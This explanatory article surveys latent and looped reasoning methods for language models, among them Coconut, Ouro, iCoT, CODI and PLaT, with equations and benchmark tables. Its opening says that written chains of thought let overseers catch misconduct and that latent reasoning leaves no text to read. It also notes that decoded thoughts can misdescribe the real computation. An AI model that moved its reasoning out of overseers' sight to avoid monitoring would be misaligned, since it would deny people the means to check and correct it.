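# Latent and recurrent-depth reasoning in language models as alternatives to written chains of thought

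## Written reasoning, hidden states and the two ways to reason without words

Latent reasoning is intermediate computation that a language model does in its hidden states, the vectors of numbers inside it, and never turns into words. Most reasoning models instead write their intermediate steps as ordinary text, called a chain of thought, and read them back before they answer. Researchers are pursuing latent methods because writing is slow, since each piece of text takes a full run of the model, and because a word can hold only a small part of what the model has computed. But people can read a written chain of thought, and overseers rely on this to catch misconduct. The subject reached a wider public in 2026, when the news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repeats some of its layers, which is one form of latent computation. OpenAI had not confirmed the report when Sebastian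 Raschka, who wrote a textbook on building reasoning models, reviewed the evidence shortly after the model's release.

### From text to hidden states and back

Ouro is a family of small open models from *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025). An Ouro model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 49,152 entries. A lookup table then turns each token into an embedding, a vector of 2,048 numbers learned in training.

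The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, 24 in the smaller Ouro model and 48 in the larger. (Ouro runs through its stack four times, but this paragraph describes a single pass.) In each layer, attention lets every position use information from itself and the positions before it, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The output is a hidden state, the vector that the model holds for one token position at one layer. It has the same length as the embedding and becomes the input to the next layer.

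Attention uses three vectors per position: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the current position's query with the keys of earlier positions and takes a weighted average of their values. Keys and values for tokens already in the text never change, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them.

After the last layer, the model uses only the last position's final hidden state to predict the next token. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, write this step as softmax(*Wh*), where *h* is that state and *W* is a matrix with one row for each vocabulary entry. The multiplication gives every possible next token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The computation from embeddings to probabilities is one forward pass. The model then samples a token, appends it to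 the text and starts another pass, in which it computes only the new position because the cache supplies the rest.

### Why one pass has a fixed number of steps

Five boxes each hold 3 red and 4 blue marbles, and then someone loses 6 marbles. How many are left? We can work this out as 3+4=7, 7×5=35 and 35−6=29. Done this way, each step after the first uses the previous result, so the multiplication can't start until the addition is done.

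Within a forward pass, each step that depends on an earlier one must happen at a higher layer. Each layer computes its hidden states from those of the layer below, starting from the embeddings, and states at the same layer do not depend on each other, whatever their positions. So if layer 10 produces the 7, only layer 11 or higher can use it to compute 35, and a 24-layer model that runs each layer once can carry out at most 24 such steps in sequence. A longer question gives the model more positions to process in parallel but does not raise this limit.

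Each layer of a model performs several operations in sequence. Counting these, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates that one pass of Google's Gemma 3 27B takes at most 11,662 elementary operations in a row at the model's maximum input length. Only 340 of those come from the length of the input. That part grows with the logarithm of the length, because attention can add up many numbers in a tree of pairwise sums.

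A large model may well print 29 straight away, because the problem takes only three steps. The limit matters for problems with long runs of steps that can't be done in parallel. Earlier theorists had shown that a transformer (the standard architecture just described) of fixed depth, answering at once, can solve only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that with *T* written steps, such a transformer can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size *T* solves.

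In the marble problem, the model writes "3+4=7", and the sampled 7 returns to the first layer as an embedding. The pass that works out 7×5 therefore has the 7 as an input from the start and can use every layer. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives the general rule that an ordinary transformer gains depth only when it produces a token and feeds it back in.

In a 2021 experiment described in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. The model solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when it had to answer immediately. The drop is consistent with the depth argument, but depth may not be the only cause, because a model trained on bare answers also has less to learn from. A model of that size and age is a poor guide to how much today's models can compute in one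 pass.

### How little a token carries

Feeding a token back gives the model another pass through its layers, but the token carries little information. It is one choice from the vocabulary, so it carries at most log₂ of the vocabulary size in bits, or about 15.6 bits for Ouro, whereas the hidden state behind that choice holds 2,048 numbers. In *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compare about 15 bits for a token with 40,960 bits for a state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each, a gap of roughly 2,700 times. These figures are capacities, and they don't show how much of a state's 40,960 bits is useful. A written chain can also make up some of the difference by being long.

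Much of the rest of the hidden work stays in the key-value cache. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that only layers above layer ℓ can read a state from layer ℓ. Suppose the pass that writes the 7 also registers, at layer 15, that a subtraction is still to come. Later tokens can use that information at layer 16 and above, but not at layer 1, where they would have the whole stack left to build on it. The top layer's output does not enter the cache. Wang and colleagues call such work "depth-frozen". To process it further from the bottom, the model must either put it into a token or work it out again at the new position.

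The restriction exists so that developers can train on all the positions of a text at once, which is possible because no layer needs a deeper layer's result from an earlier position. Wang and colleagues observe that the restriction has no benefit during generation, when the model produces one token at a time anyway. Most latent methods relax it somewhere and then need another way to keep training efficient.

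### Recurrence across positions and recurrence across depth

A written chain of thought is already a kind of recurrence, in which each step passes a word to the next. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) likewise describes intermediate tokens as a sort of recurrent state. Without written words, hidden computation can recur in two places instead.

One way to reason without words is across token positions. The model uses its final hidden state as the next position's input, in place of a word embedding, without sampling a word. Coconut, the system that Hao and colleagues built, works this way, and they call such a state a continuous thought. A run of continuous thoughts is no deeper in layers than a written chain with the same number of positions, since each position takes one pass through the layers either way. However, a continuous thought can carry more information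 from one pass to the next than a sampled word can, though it leaves no text to read.

The other is across depth. A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, applies the same group of layers several times to the same token before it predicts the next one. If *M* stands for the whole stack, an ordinary model computes

output(*M*(embed(*x*)))

and Ouro, with a loop count of four, computes

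output(*M*(*M*(*M*(*M*(embed(*x*)))))).

The larger Ouro model runs its 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192 layers. Other looped models, such as Huginn, from *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* by Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), repeat only a block in the middle of the stack. Looping adds no new positions, so the text doesn't get longer, which is what the title of *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) refers to. Raschka compares looping with the recurrent neural networks that preceded transformers. Those networks carry a state from one word to the next, while a looped model sends a single word's state through the same layers again.

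Many authors call the two axes horizontal and vertical, but they disagree about which systems belong on each. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) and *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) put Coconut on the horizontal axis. The survey by Zhu and colleagues classifies it as vertical recurrence because the state goes back through the same layers. Nobody disputes how Coconut works. It is safer to ask whether a system's state arrives at the next position or the same one.

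Some methods called latent reasoning have neither kind of recurrence. *Reasoning Beyond Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) classes them as "representational". In one version, trainers start with examples that include the written steps, then remove the steps in stages until the model prints the answer directly. The model now does in one ordinary forward pass what it used to write out. It still has the same number of layers, so the limit on dependent steps is unchanged. *Ceiling of a Task* proves that training cannot lift this limit, because a transformer without the content of its chain does no better on a task than the best shallow circuit. Replacing the steps with filler tokens does not help either, since this adds positions but no depth.

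On the marble problem the schemes divide the work like this:

| Scheme | Written | Hidden | What recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model answers at once, with or without training to compress the steps | 29 | 7 and 35, at successive layers of one pass | Nothing |
| Written chain of thought | 7, 35, 29 | The working inside each pass | The sampled token |
| Continuous thoughts | 29 | 7 and 35, at extra positions | The final hidden state, across positions |
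| Looped model answers at once | 29 | 7 and 35, in successive loops at one position | The layers, across depth |
| Looped model writes a chain | 7, 35, 29 | The working inside each pass, which is now deeper | The layers and the sampled token |

The hidden column is written as if the model follows the same steps a person would, but it does not have to. For instance, the training objective of Hao and colleagues rewards a continuous thought for helping to predict the text that follows, not for encoding the step it replaced, so there may be no vector that simply means 7.

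### Combining the two, and keeping the words

A single model can use both kinds of recurrence. Aviss's design gives every layer a stream that carries its state to the next position, and allows up to four passes through the stack before each token. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn can start a token's loop from the final state of the previous token's loop.

Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, insert a block of extra positions between the question and the answer and run the model over the whole block several times, so that all the positions develop in parallel. On the marble problem, the model would work out 7, 35 and 29 together over the loops. Unlike Coconut's training, theirs also ties each hidden position to the token a written chain would have there.

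Other designs still generate written tokens but also feed the hidden state back into the model. Wang and colleagues use a learned gate to combine the sampled token and the final hidden state into the next input. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) uses a simpler method, adding a learned transformation of the previous top-layer state to the token's embedding. Either model could write 7, 35 and 29 as usual while also carrying forward information that doesn't appear in the text.

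A looped model can also write a full chain of thought, because the looping happens while the model produces each token and doesn't determine what the tokens are used for. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro on about 8.3 million examples, mostly mathematics and code, to make Ouro-Thinking, which reasons in text and runs its layers four times for each token. Geiping and colleagues likewise present recurrent depth as compatible with longer written reasoning. Looping puts more unwritten computation behind each written token, so the model may need fewer tokens, but knowing that a model is looped is not enough to tell how much of its reasoning is written.

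## Feeding the hidden state back in place of a word

Most later work on continuous thoughts builds on Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao and colleagues developed at Meta. They changed almost nothing in the model, except that for part of the run it passes its final hidden state straight to the next position instead of a word. The difficulty is in training a model to use that state.

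### The update rule

Write *e*(*x*) for the embedding of token *x*, *h*ₜ for the final hidden state at position *t*, and *u*ₜ for the vector that enters the first layer there. When a model writes text, it samples a token *x*ₜ₊₁ and sets *u*ₜ₊₁ = *e*(*x*ₜ₊₁). In Coconut's latent mode the rule is

*u*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ

One special token opens the latent stretch and another closes it. The opening marker comes right after the question, and its final hidden state becomes the first continuous thought. If the marker sits at position *i* and the model uses *n* thoughts, the full input is

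*e*(*x*₁), …, *e*(*x*ᵢ), *h*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₊₁, …, *h*ᵢ₊ₙ₋₁, *e*(closing marker), …

After the closing marker, the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens, which can use all the thoughts through attention. Feeding the hidden state back needs no adapter, because the state has the same length as an embedding and the model's last normalisation step keeps the state's values from growing too large.

The model samples no tokens in latent mode, so it has no obvious way to signal that it has finished. Hao and colleagues tried both a small classifier that decides after each thought whether to stop and a fixed number of thoughts for every problem. They kept the fixed number because it was simpler and worked about as well.

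### Replacing the written steps in stages

A pretrained model has never received a hidden state as input, and nobody knows the right value of a thought. Hao and colleagues therefore begin with written solutions and remove them a step at a time. At stage *k*, they replace the first *k* written steps with *k* × *c* thoughts, where *c* is the number of thoughts per step. The training loss covers only the text after the thoughts.

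Here is the marble problem from the previous section with *c* = 1:

| Stage | What stands between question and answer | What the loss covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3+4=7, 7×5=35, 35−6=29 | All three steps and the answer |
| 1 | One thought, then 7×5=35, 35−6=29 | The last two steps and the answer |
| 2 | Two thoughts, then 35−6=29 | The last step and the answer |
| 3 | Three thoughts | The answer, 29 |

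At stage 1 the model has to write "7×5=35" without having written the 7, so it learns to put something useful in the thought. At stage 3 the only feedback is whether the model gets 29, but by then it can already produce two useful thoughts and has to learn only one more.

*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes the stage-*k* loss as the average over training examples of

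−log *p*(*s*ₖ₊₁, …, *s*_M | *h*ₖ, *x*)

where *x* is the question, *s*₁ to *s*_M are the written steps and *h*ₖ is the latest thought. This is slightly simplified, since Coconut's later tokens can also attend to the earlier thoughts, and the answer counts as part of the remaining text.

For arithmetic problems, Hao and colleagues used two thoughts per step and three stages. They then added a stage that kept the six thoughts and deleted any remaining text from longer solutions. For logic problems, they used one thought per step and six stages.

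### Results with GPT-2

The main experiments used GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters that was then five years old. The arithmetic test was GSM8K, with about 386,000 synthetic problems for training. In ProntoQA, the model must decide whether a statement follows from a chain of rules about invented categories. In ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues created, it must decide which of two invented categories something belongs to. The ProsQA rules form a network with many dead ends and an average of 23 nodes and 36 links.

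The table gives accuracy, with the average number of generated positions in brackets. This number includes Coconut's thoughts but excludes pause tokens, which are learned placeholders that carry nothing forward from the previous position.

| Training and reasoning | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| No reasoning | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |
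| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% (8.2) | 52.4% (9.0) | 76.1% (14.2) |
| Stages, but no thoughts | 21.6% (2.3) | 99.9% (3.0) | 95.5% (8.2) |
| Stages, with pause tokens as thoughts | 24.1% (2.2) | 100.0% (3.0) | 96.6% (8.2) |

Nearly all of Coconut's gain on ProsQA appears without latent thoughts. Coconut beats written reasoning there by almost 20 points with less than a third of the positions, but a model that went through the same training stages with no thoughts came within 1.5 points of Coconut, and the pause-token model came within half a point. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) uses the pause-token model as a control because it keeps the extra positions, the format and the curriculum, and removes only the feedback. Hao and colleagues nevertheless attribute the ProsQA result to thoughts that hold several search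 paths at once. They accept that computing capacity may not be the bottleneck on the two logic tasks.

The thoughts make a clear difference only on GSM8K, where Coconut beats the pause-token control by 10 points. An earlier method, iCoT, removes the written chain token by token and adds no thoughts. It reached 30.0%, about 4 points below Coconut. So the feedback may add anywhere from 4 to 10 points on this test, depending on the comparison. Coconut still scores almost 9 points below the written chain.

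Without the stages, Coconut does no better than a model that answers immediately, and its accuracy on ProntoQA's true-or-false questions falls to roughly that of guessing. The ProsQA baseline is also somewhat uncertain. When *The Illusion of Superposition* (2026) repeated the training, Coconut reached 99% and the written chain reached 85.3%, compared with 77.5% for the written chain in the original paper. The gap between the two methods was smaller, though the new figures come from a single training run and 300 validation problems, so they aren't strictly comparable with the original ones.

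### A task that needs the thoughts

*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that is much harder to solve by shortcuts. Each problem has two separate, identically shaped trees of 20 nodes. The model sees a starting node in one tree and two candidate nodes, one at the same position in each tree, and must pick the candidate that the starting node can reach. The candidates have the same depth and the same number of links, so the model can't identify the right one from its surroundings.

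A two-layer model that answered immediately scored 48.3%, where guessing gets 50%. Training it on a curriculum of gradually harder problems, still without thoughts, gave 49.0%. Thoughts without the curriculum gave 47.8%, and the two together gave 99.9%. Unlike on ProsQA, the curriculum alone did not help, probably because the model has too few layers. The correct node is 8.3 links away on average, too far for two layers to follow in one pass, whereas GPT-2 has twelve layers for ProsQA's six steps or fewer.

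Gatmiry and colleagues train the model without written steps. At stage *s*, they ask for nodes up to *s*+1 links away, allow up to *s* thoughts and check only the answer. A model can therefore learn to form these thoughts without a written chain for them to replace, provided that trainers can produce easier versions of the same problem. This is simple for synthetic trees but much harder for most problems that people give to reasoning models.

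### Why training is slow

When a model trains on a written chain, the whole text is known in advance, so one forward pass covers all of it. Latent thoughts don't exist until the model computes them, and each one depends on the one before. Training with *n* thoughts therefore takes *n*+1 sequential forward passes, one for each thought and a last one to compute the loss on the remaining text. The marble problem takes four passes at stage 3, or seven with two thoughts per step. A key-value cache avoids repeated computation, but the passes still have to run one after another.

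The backward pass has a similar problem. Training must trace the answer's error back through each thought, from last to first, so it has to keep the intermediate results of every forward pass in memory. Training on a written chain avoids this because the tokens are fixed data, and no error signal has to pass back through them.

Wu, Teng and Tu (2025), in *Parallel Continuous Chain-of-Thought with Jacobi Iteration*, measured training time on GPT-2. Training took 24.9 hours with twelve sequential latent thoughts and 4.4 hours with a written chain. Part of the difference comes from distillation, since the latent model also learned from a written chain. The same distillation with no latent thoughts took 11.2 hours, so the thoughts roughly doubled the time.

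One way to reduce the memory and time needed for training is to trace the error back through only the last few thoughts. When Gatmiry and colleagues traced it through only the last five, peak memory fell from 5.78 to 1.55 GiB and each training step took 63% as long. Accuracy also fell to 51.0%, because updates meant to improve the late thoughts made the early ones worse. They restored accuracy to 97.4% by regularly checking every earlier difficulty level and returning to any where accuracy had slipped. The forward passes still have to run one after another.

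### Updating all the thoughts at once

Wu and colleagues shorten the forward computation with Jacobi iteration, a standard way of solving equations by updating every unknown at once from its previous value. Their system, PCCoT, first puts placeholders in all the thought positions and runs the model over them together. It then gives each position the hidden state that its left-hand neighbour produced in the pass before:

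*u*ⱼ in pass *p*+1 = *h*ⱼ₋₁ in pass *p*

The first thought depends only on the question, so it is correct after one pass, the second after two, and so on. *ParaTTT* (2026) notes that the result becomes exact after as many passes as there are thoughts. Running all the passes would save nothing, so PCCoT stops early. With 24 thoughts, it makes three extra passes, for a total of four instead of 25. GPT-2's training time dropped to 13.7 hours, and its GSM8K accuracy was 49.5%, compared with 48.2% for twelve sequential thoughts.

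Stopping this early removes most of the depth that a sequential chain offers, because no thought in PCCoT results from more than four passes, wherever it sits in the row. Accuracy didn't suffer, which suggests that these school problems never needed that depth. Accuracy generally peaked at about three extra passes, and training became unstable with many more, even though more passes should bring PCCoT closer to the sequential method. The thoughts also failed to settle on stable values, and Wu and colleagues say they cannot explain why.

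The results with Llama 3.2 1B, a newer model about ten times the size of GPT-2, raise a more basic doubt about whether latent thoughts help. PCCoT scored 53.4%, the same training without any thoughts scored 52.4%, and sequential thoughts scored 50.5%. A written chain of thought scored 61.6%.

Other designs avoid the bottleneck by giving the hidden steps more guidance. Fan and colleagues' looped method ties its hidden positions to the written steps, and its accuracy kept rising up to six loops, the most they report.

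In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) return to using words. As the model reads the question, a small module turns the model's upper-layer states into short written thoughts, and another compresses these into vectors that the model adds to the next part of its input. The training data supply the correct thoughts, so all the parts can train in parallel. On GSM8K, this method scored 42.2%, compared with 34.1% for a model that answered immediately and 60.5% for one that wrote a full chain of thought.

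### Larger models and PLaT

Coconut's advantage shrinks as models grow. Hao and colleagues report that it raised GSM8K scores from 16.5% to 34.1% for GPT-2, from 26.0% to 31.7% for Llama 3.2 3B, and from 42.2% to 43.6% for Llama 3 8B. They suggest that larger models' extensive training on language makes the switch to hidden states harder. The larger models also had only one thought per step and far fewer rounds of training. When Amos and colleagues reran Coconut on small Qwen2.5 models, it scored 32.7%, slightly below the model that didn't reason.

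*Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces PLaT, a system with two networks, a Planner and a Decoder. The Planner produces a series of vectors much as Coconut does, except that a small extra network adjusts each hidden state before it becomes the next input. The Decoder can turn any of these vectors into up to eight tokens of text. It doesn't receive the question or any earlier text, and its output isn't fed back to the Planner.

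The two networks train together, and the Decoder learns to reproduce the written solution from the vectors, eight tokens at a time. Each vector therefore corresponds to a specific piece of text, unlike Coconut's thoughts, and training doesn't need stages. In the marble problem, the first vector must contain enough information for the Decoder to write the opening tokens of "3+4=7, 7×5=35". The run ends once the Decoder has written "The answer is:" and an answer, so harder problems can receive more vectors.

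The Decoder can skip writing out the intermediate steps and only check whether each vector begins the answer. In this mode, GPT-2 took 238 milliseconds per problem, compared with 350 for a written chain and 101 for Coconut.

Wang, Peng and colleagues compared the methods on GSM8K. The first figure in each cell is the accuracy of a single sampled answer, and the second is the share of problems for which at least one of 128 samples was right. CODI trains continuous thoughts by distillation.

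| Method | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 35.3% / 86.3% | 50.0% / 93.2% | 58.9% / 96.7% |
| Coconut | 32.9% / 66.2% | 27.5% / 58.1% | 28.4% / 75.9% |
| CODI | 40.2% / 69.9% | 54.6% / 72.4% | 57.2% / 83.2% |
| PLaT | 18.4% / 76.1% | 36.2% / 80.6% | 39.9% / 84.8% |

With a written chain, single-answer accuracy rises by more than 20 points from GPT-2 to the 3B model, while Coconut's accuracy drops. The researchers may have tuned Coconut less well than their own method, and they had to lower its learning rate on the 1B model to keep training stable. Still, results from the original paper and the Qwen2.5 rerun suggest the same pattern.

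PLaT is poor at getting a single answer right, but when many answers are sampled, it is more likely than the other latent methods to include a correct one. The extra variety comes from the Decoder, since the Planner always produces the same vectors for a given question. That variety is useful only if something else can pick out the correct sample. A written chain does better on both measures at every size, and the gap is wider on harder problems. After separate training on long solutions, the better of two PLaT versions got 2.5% of single answers right on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 16.2% for a written chain. Wang, Peng and colleagues warn that the Decoder's text can be fluent and still misdescribe the computation behind the answer.

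### Keeping the word and adding the state

The larger successes of 2026 come from designs that feed back the hidden state together with the sampled word. Wang and colleagues trained one such design, their full-bandwidth transformer, at 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. It matched or came close to ordinary transformers trained on about 1.5 times as much text.

These models also train with parallel passes, and *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* reports that two or three passes usually come close to the exact result. Generation needs no extra passes per token, because the previous token's state is already available when the model starts the next one.

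Coconut feeds back the final hidden state, which may not be the best choice. In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried feeding back states from different depths in two models and got the lowest loss with a block slightly below the top. They suggest that the final state is too specialised for predicting the next word, and the next position receives that word anyway.

In *The Temporal Residual*, Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026) added feedback to a pretrained model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, by training it on 5 billion more tokens. The pretrained layers were not trained to handle a hidden state carried over from an earlier step, so this state travels in a second stream alongside the usual one. Each part of a layer learns how much of the second stream to use, starting from zero, so the model is initially unchanged. After training, it scored 7 points higher on the AIME 2024 mathematics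 competition and 13 points higher on AIME 2025 than an ordinary model given the same training data, with solutions about 9% shorter.

The number of passes mattered. Training with two parallel passes gave the lowest loss of the eight recipes when the model was tested with two passes, but no gain when it generated text one token at a time. Cai and colleagues settled on six passes and backpropagated the error through the last two.

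They also tested whether the carried state could replace written reasoning. They trained the model with filler tokens in place of part of each written chain, then tested it on GSM8K problems with no visible reasoning. It got 21% right when it answered at once and 40% after a thousand filler tokens. An ordinary model with the same training gained nothing from the filler, and the improvement disappeared when they set the carried state to zero. This is stronger evidence of useful hidden computation than Coconut's results on ProsQA, because neither control here improved with filler. But the ordinary model scores above 90% on the same test when it writes out its reasoning.

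## Distilling written reasoning into hidden computation

Coconut's latent thoughts get their training signal only from the text that follows them, which by the last stage is just the answer. A model that writes out its reasoning could provide much more signal, since it produces the intermediate steps along with hidden states, keys and values that another model can learn to imitate. Distillation trains one model, or one mode of a model, to reproduce the outputs or internal states of another. Here the student learns from a teacher that reasons in text, but doesn't write out its own reasoning. The methods differ mainly in which of the teacher's outputs or internal states the student has to match.

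### Matching the teacher's hidden states

Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, start with a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write out its steps. While this teacher writes a solution, every layer holds a hidden state for every written token, which makes a grid of *L* layers by *T* tokens. The student writes no steps, so it has only its layers to work with, and Deng and colleagues keep one teacher state per layer. They move diagonally through the grid, from the bottom layer at the first token towards the top layer at a late one. For layer *l* they take the state at token

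*t*ₗ = min(⌊1 + Δ(*l* − 1)⌋, *T*)

where Δ sets the spacing. Each layer of the student then corresponds to a slightly later point in the teacher's solution. On four-digit multiplication, the diagonal gave 100% validation accuracy, compared with 84.4% for the top layer's states and 29.9% for the states at the first token.

Training has three stages. First, the student learns to answer from the question and the teacher's *L* states, which replace its own states just after the question. Next, a second network called the emulator learns to predict those states from the question alone, by minimising the squared error

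Σₗ ‖*z*ₗ − *ẑ*ₗ‖²

where *z*ₗ is the teacher's state and *ẑ*ₗ the prediction. In the last stage, the emulator supplies the student's states and the two networks train together on the answer.

Squared error works badly when a problem has several good solutions. A written solution to the marble problem could equally well begin with 4+3, and the prediction with the lowest average error lies halfway between the two versions and matches neither. For GSM8K, the emulator therefore predicts a separate vector for each token that the teacher might be writing at that point, along with a probability for each token. The loss becomes

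Σₗ [½‖*z*ₗ − *f*(*h*ₗ, *c*ₗ)‖² − log *P*(*c*ₗ)]

where *h*ₗ is the emulator's own state, *c*ₗ is the token the teacher actually wrote, and *f* gives the vector predicted for that token. With GPT-2 Small, this raised validation accuracy from 11.2% to 20.2%.

Inference uses only the emulator and the student. The emulator processes the question and passes its predicted states to the student, which writes the answer directly. With the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, this system got 96% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with 2% for the same model trained only on answers. On GSM8K it scored 22%, compared with 17% for answering directly and 44% for writing out a chain of thought.

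Much of the GSM8K score came from the last stage of training, which raised GPT-2 Medium's validation accuracy from 9.4% to 21.9%. Before that stage, the emulator's top tokens looked like the teacher's steps, but afterwards they no longer made sense to a reader. The student therefore seems to have started from the teacher's states and then moved away from them.

### Deleting the written steps from the front

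Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, got better results without a separate teacher or emulator. Their method, stepwise internalisation, is the iCoT baseline from the comparison with Coconut. One model first learns to write full solutions, and then training deletes the solution's tokens from the front until only the answer remains. If *z*₁ to *z*ₘ are the written tokens, *y* is the answer and *s* tokens are gone, the loss is

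−log *P*(*z*ₛ₊₁, …, *z*ₘ, *y* | *x*)

Counting each number and symbol in the marble problem as one token and ignoring the commas, the solution has 15 tokens:

| Tokens deleted | What the model still writes | What it must work out before writing anything |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3+4=7, 7×5=35, 35−6=29, then the answer | Nothing |
| 5 | 7×5=35, 35−6=29, then the answer | 3+4 |
| 10 | 35−6=29, then the answer | 3+4 and 7×5 |
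| 15 | The answer, 29 | All three steps |

Unlike in Coconut, nothing takes the place of the deleted steps, so the finished student is an ordinary model that answers immediately.

Deleting steps from the end worked much worse than deleting them from the beginning, probably because the late steps depend on the early ones and the model would have only a few positions left in which to compute them. When the early steps are deleted first, the model can spread the work of computing them over the positions of the question.

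Each deletion also changes the loss abruptly. To soften this, Deng, Choi and Shieber delete a few extra tokens about 2% of the time, so the model is partly trained on the next stage in advance. They also reset the optimiser after each deletion, because its running estimates no longer fit the loss. On seven-digit multiplication, accuracy fell to zero and never fully recovered without either of these measures. Even with them, one of two nine-digit runs that differed only in random seed failed.

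The table gives GPT-2 Small's accuracy, with multiplication columns labelled by the number of digits in each factor.

| Method | 4×4 | 5×5 | 7×7 | 9×9 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 41% |
| Answer at once | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Matching hidden states | 97% | 10% | – | – | 20% |
| Stepwise internalisation | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% | 30% |

The 2023 paper suggested that GPT-2 Small failed at five-digit multiplication because it has only 12 layers. Stepwise internalisation shows that 12 layers are enough, so the earlier training method must have caused the failure. This result is consistent with the limit on dependent steps in one forward pass, because the model writes the product one digit at a time, lowest first. The product of two nine-digit numbers has 17 or 18 digits, and the model computes each in a new pass that can use the digits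 already written.

On GSM8K, where answers are only a token or two long, the method is much less accurate than written reasoning. Mistral 7B scored 51% after internalisation and 68% with a written chain. Phi-3 3.8B scored 31% after internalisation, only 3 points more than when trained on answers alone, and 74% with a written chain. The method also does poorly with wordier solutions. In experiments reported with CODI, the next method, GPT-2 trained this way on full-sentence solutions scored 3.2%. Llama 3.2 1B scored 19.0% even with equation-only solutions, well below the 30.9% it reached without any reasoning in training.

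### CODI: one model in two modes

CODI, from Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, brings back Coconut's continuous thoughts but drops the stages. One model is both teacher and student. In teacher mode it learns to write the steps and the answer, and in student mode it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. The total loss is

*L* = α*L*(teacher) + β*L*(student) + γ*L*(match)

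The first two terms are ordinary prediction losses. *L*(teacher) covers the written steps and the answer, while *L*(student) covers only the answer, given the question and the thoughts. The third compares the model's hidden states in the two modes at a single position:

*L*(match) = (1/*M*) Σₗ |*h*ₗ(teacher) − *h*ₗ(student)|

where *M* is the number of layers. The position is the colon in "The answer is:", directly before the answer. In teacher mode, the colon can draw on the written steps through attention, and in student mode it can draw only on the thoughts. The loss therefore pushes the thoughts to prepare the model for the answer in the same way that the written steps do. Its gradient reaches only the student's states, so the teacher's states are not pulled towards the student's. Shen and colleagues also rescale each layer, since hidden states are much larger in some layers than in others.

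The teacher's solutions leave out their last step. If the marble solution included 35−6=29, the state at the colon could just copy the 29 and contain little about how to reach it. GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 31.7% when the solutions kept their last step, and to 24.5% when the matching loss was removed instead. Using a separate, frozen teacher gave only 27.1%, but accuracy recovered to 42.2% when the student also learned to write solutions. Learning to write solutions therefore seems to matter more than sharing weights with the teacher.

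At inference, the model runs only in student mode. A small added network adjusts each thought before it becomes the next input. After the sixth thought, the system inserts the closing marker and the model writes its answer. Six thoughts and two markers replace about 25 written tokens, a compression of 3.1 times. For solutions written in full sentences, the compression is 7.8 times.

On GSM8K, CODI almost matched written reasoning with GPT-2, scoring 43.7% against 44.1%, but fell further behind with Llama 3.2 1B, scoring 55.6% against 61.6%. With full-sentence solutions, it scored slightly above the written chain on GPT-2 (35.3% against 34.8%) and below it on Llama (49.7% against 54.1%). *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* reports that removing the latent thoughts at test time lowered GPT-2's score from 41.8% to 25.6%, so they do contribute to accuracy.

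### Why more thoughts can make a model worse

A written chain can grow with the problem, and longer chains often help, but adding continuous thoughts has helped only up to a point. When Shen and colleagues varied the number of thoughts, CODI and Coconut both performed best with six. The researchers suggest that most GSM8K problems don't need more and that longer sequences are harder to train. The only training signal for the first thought comes from the end of the sequence, six or more steps away.

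Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a more serious failure in *SIM-CoT* when they gave Coconut more latent steps. Accuracy generally rose from one latent step to four, but at five it became unstable and fell as low as 12.5%. In the failed models, the latent thoughts had become nearly identical to one another and had drifted away from the word embeddings. Reading them through the model's output layer gave mostly numbers and almost no operators. On the marble problem, such a model might still represent 7, 5 and 6 but not whether to multiply or subtract.

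SIM-CoT gives each thought its own target. During training, a second language model, the decoder, receives one thought and must write out the matching step. The first thought must be enough to produce "3+4=7", the second "7×5=35" and the third "35−6=29". For *K* thoughts, the added loss is

*L*(step) = −Σₖ log *p*(*s*ₖ | *z*ₖ)

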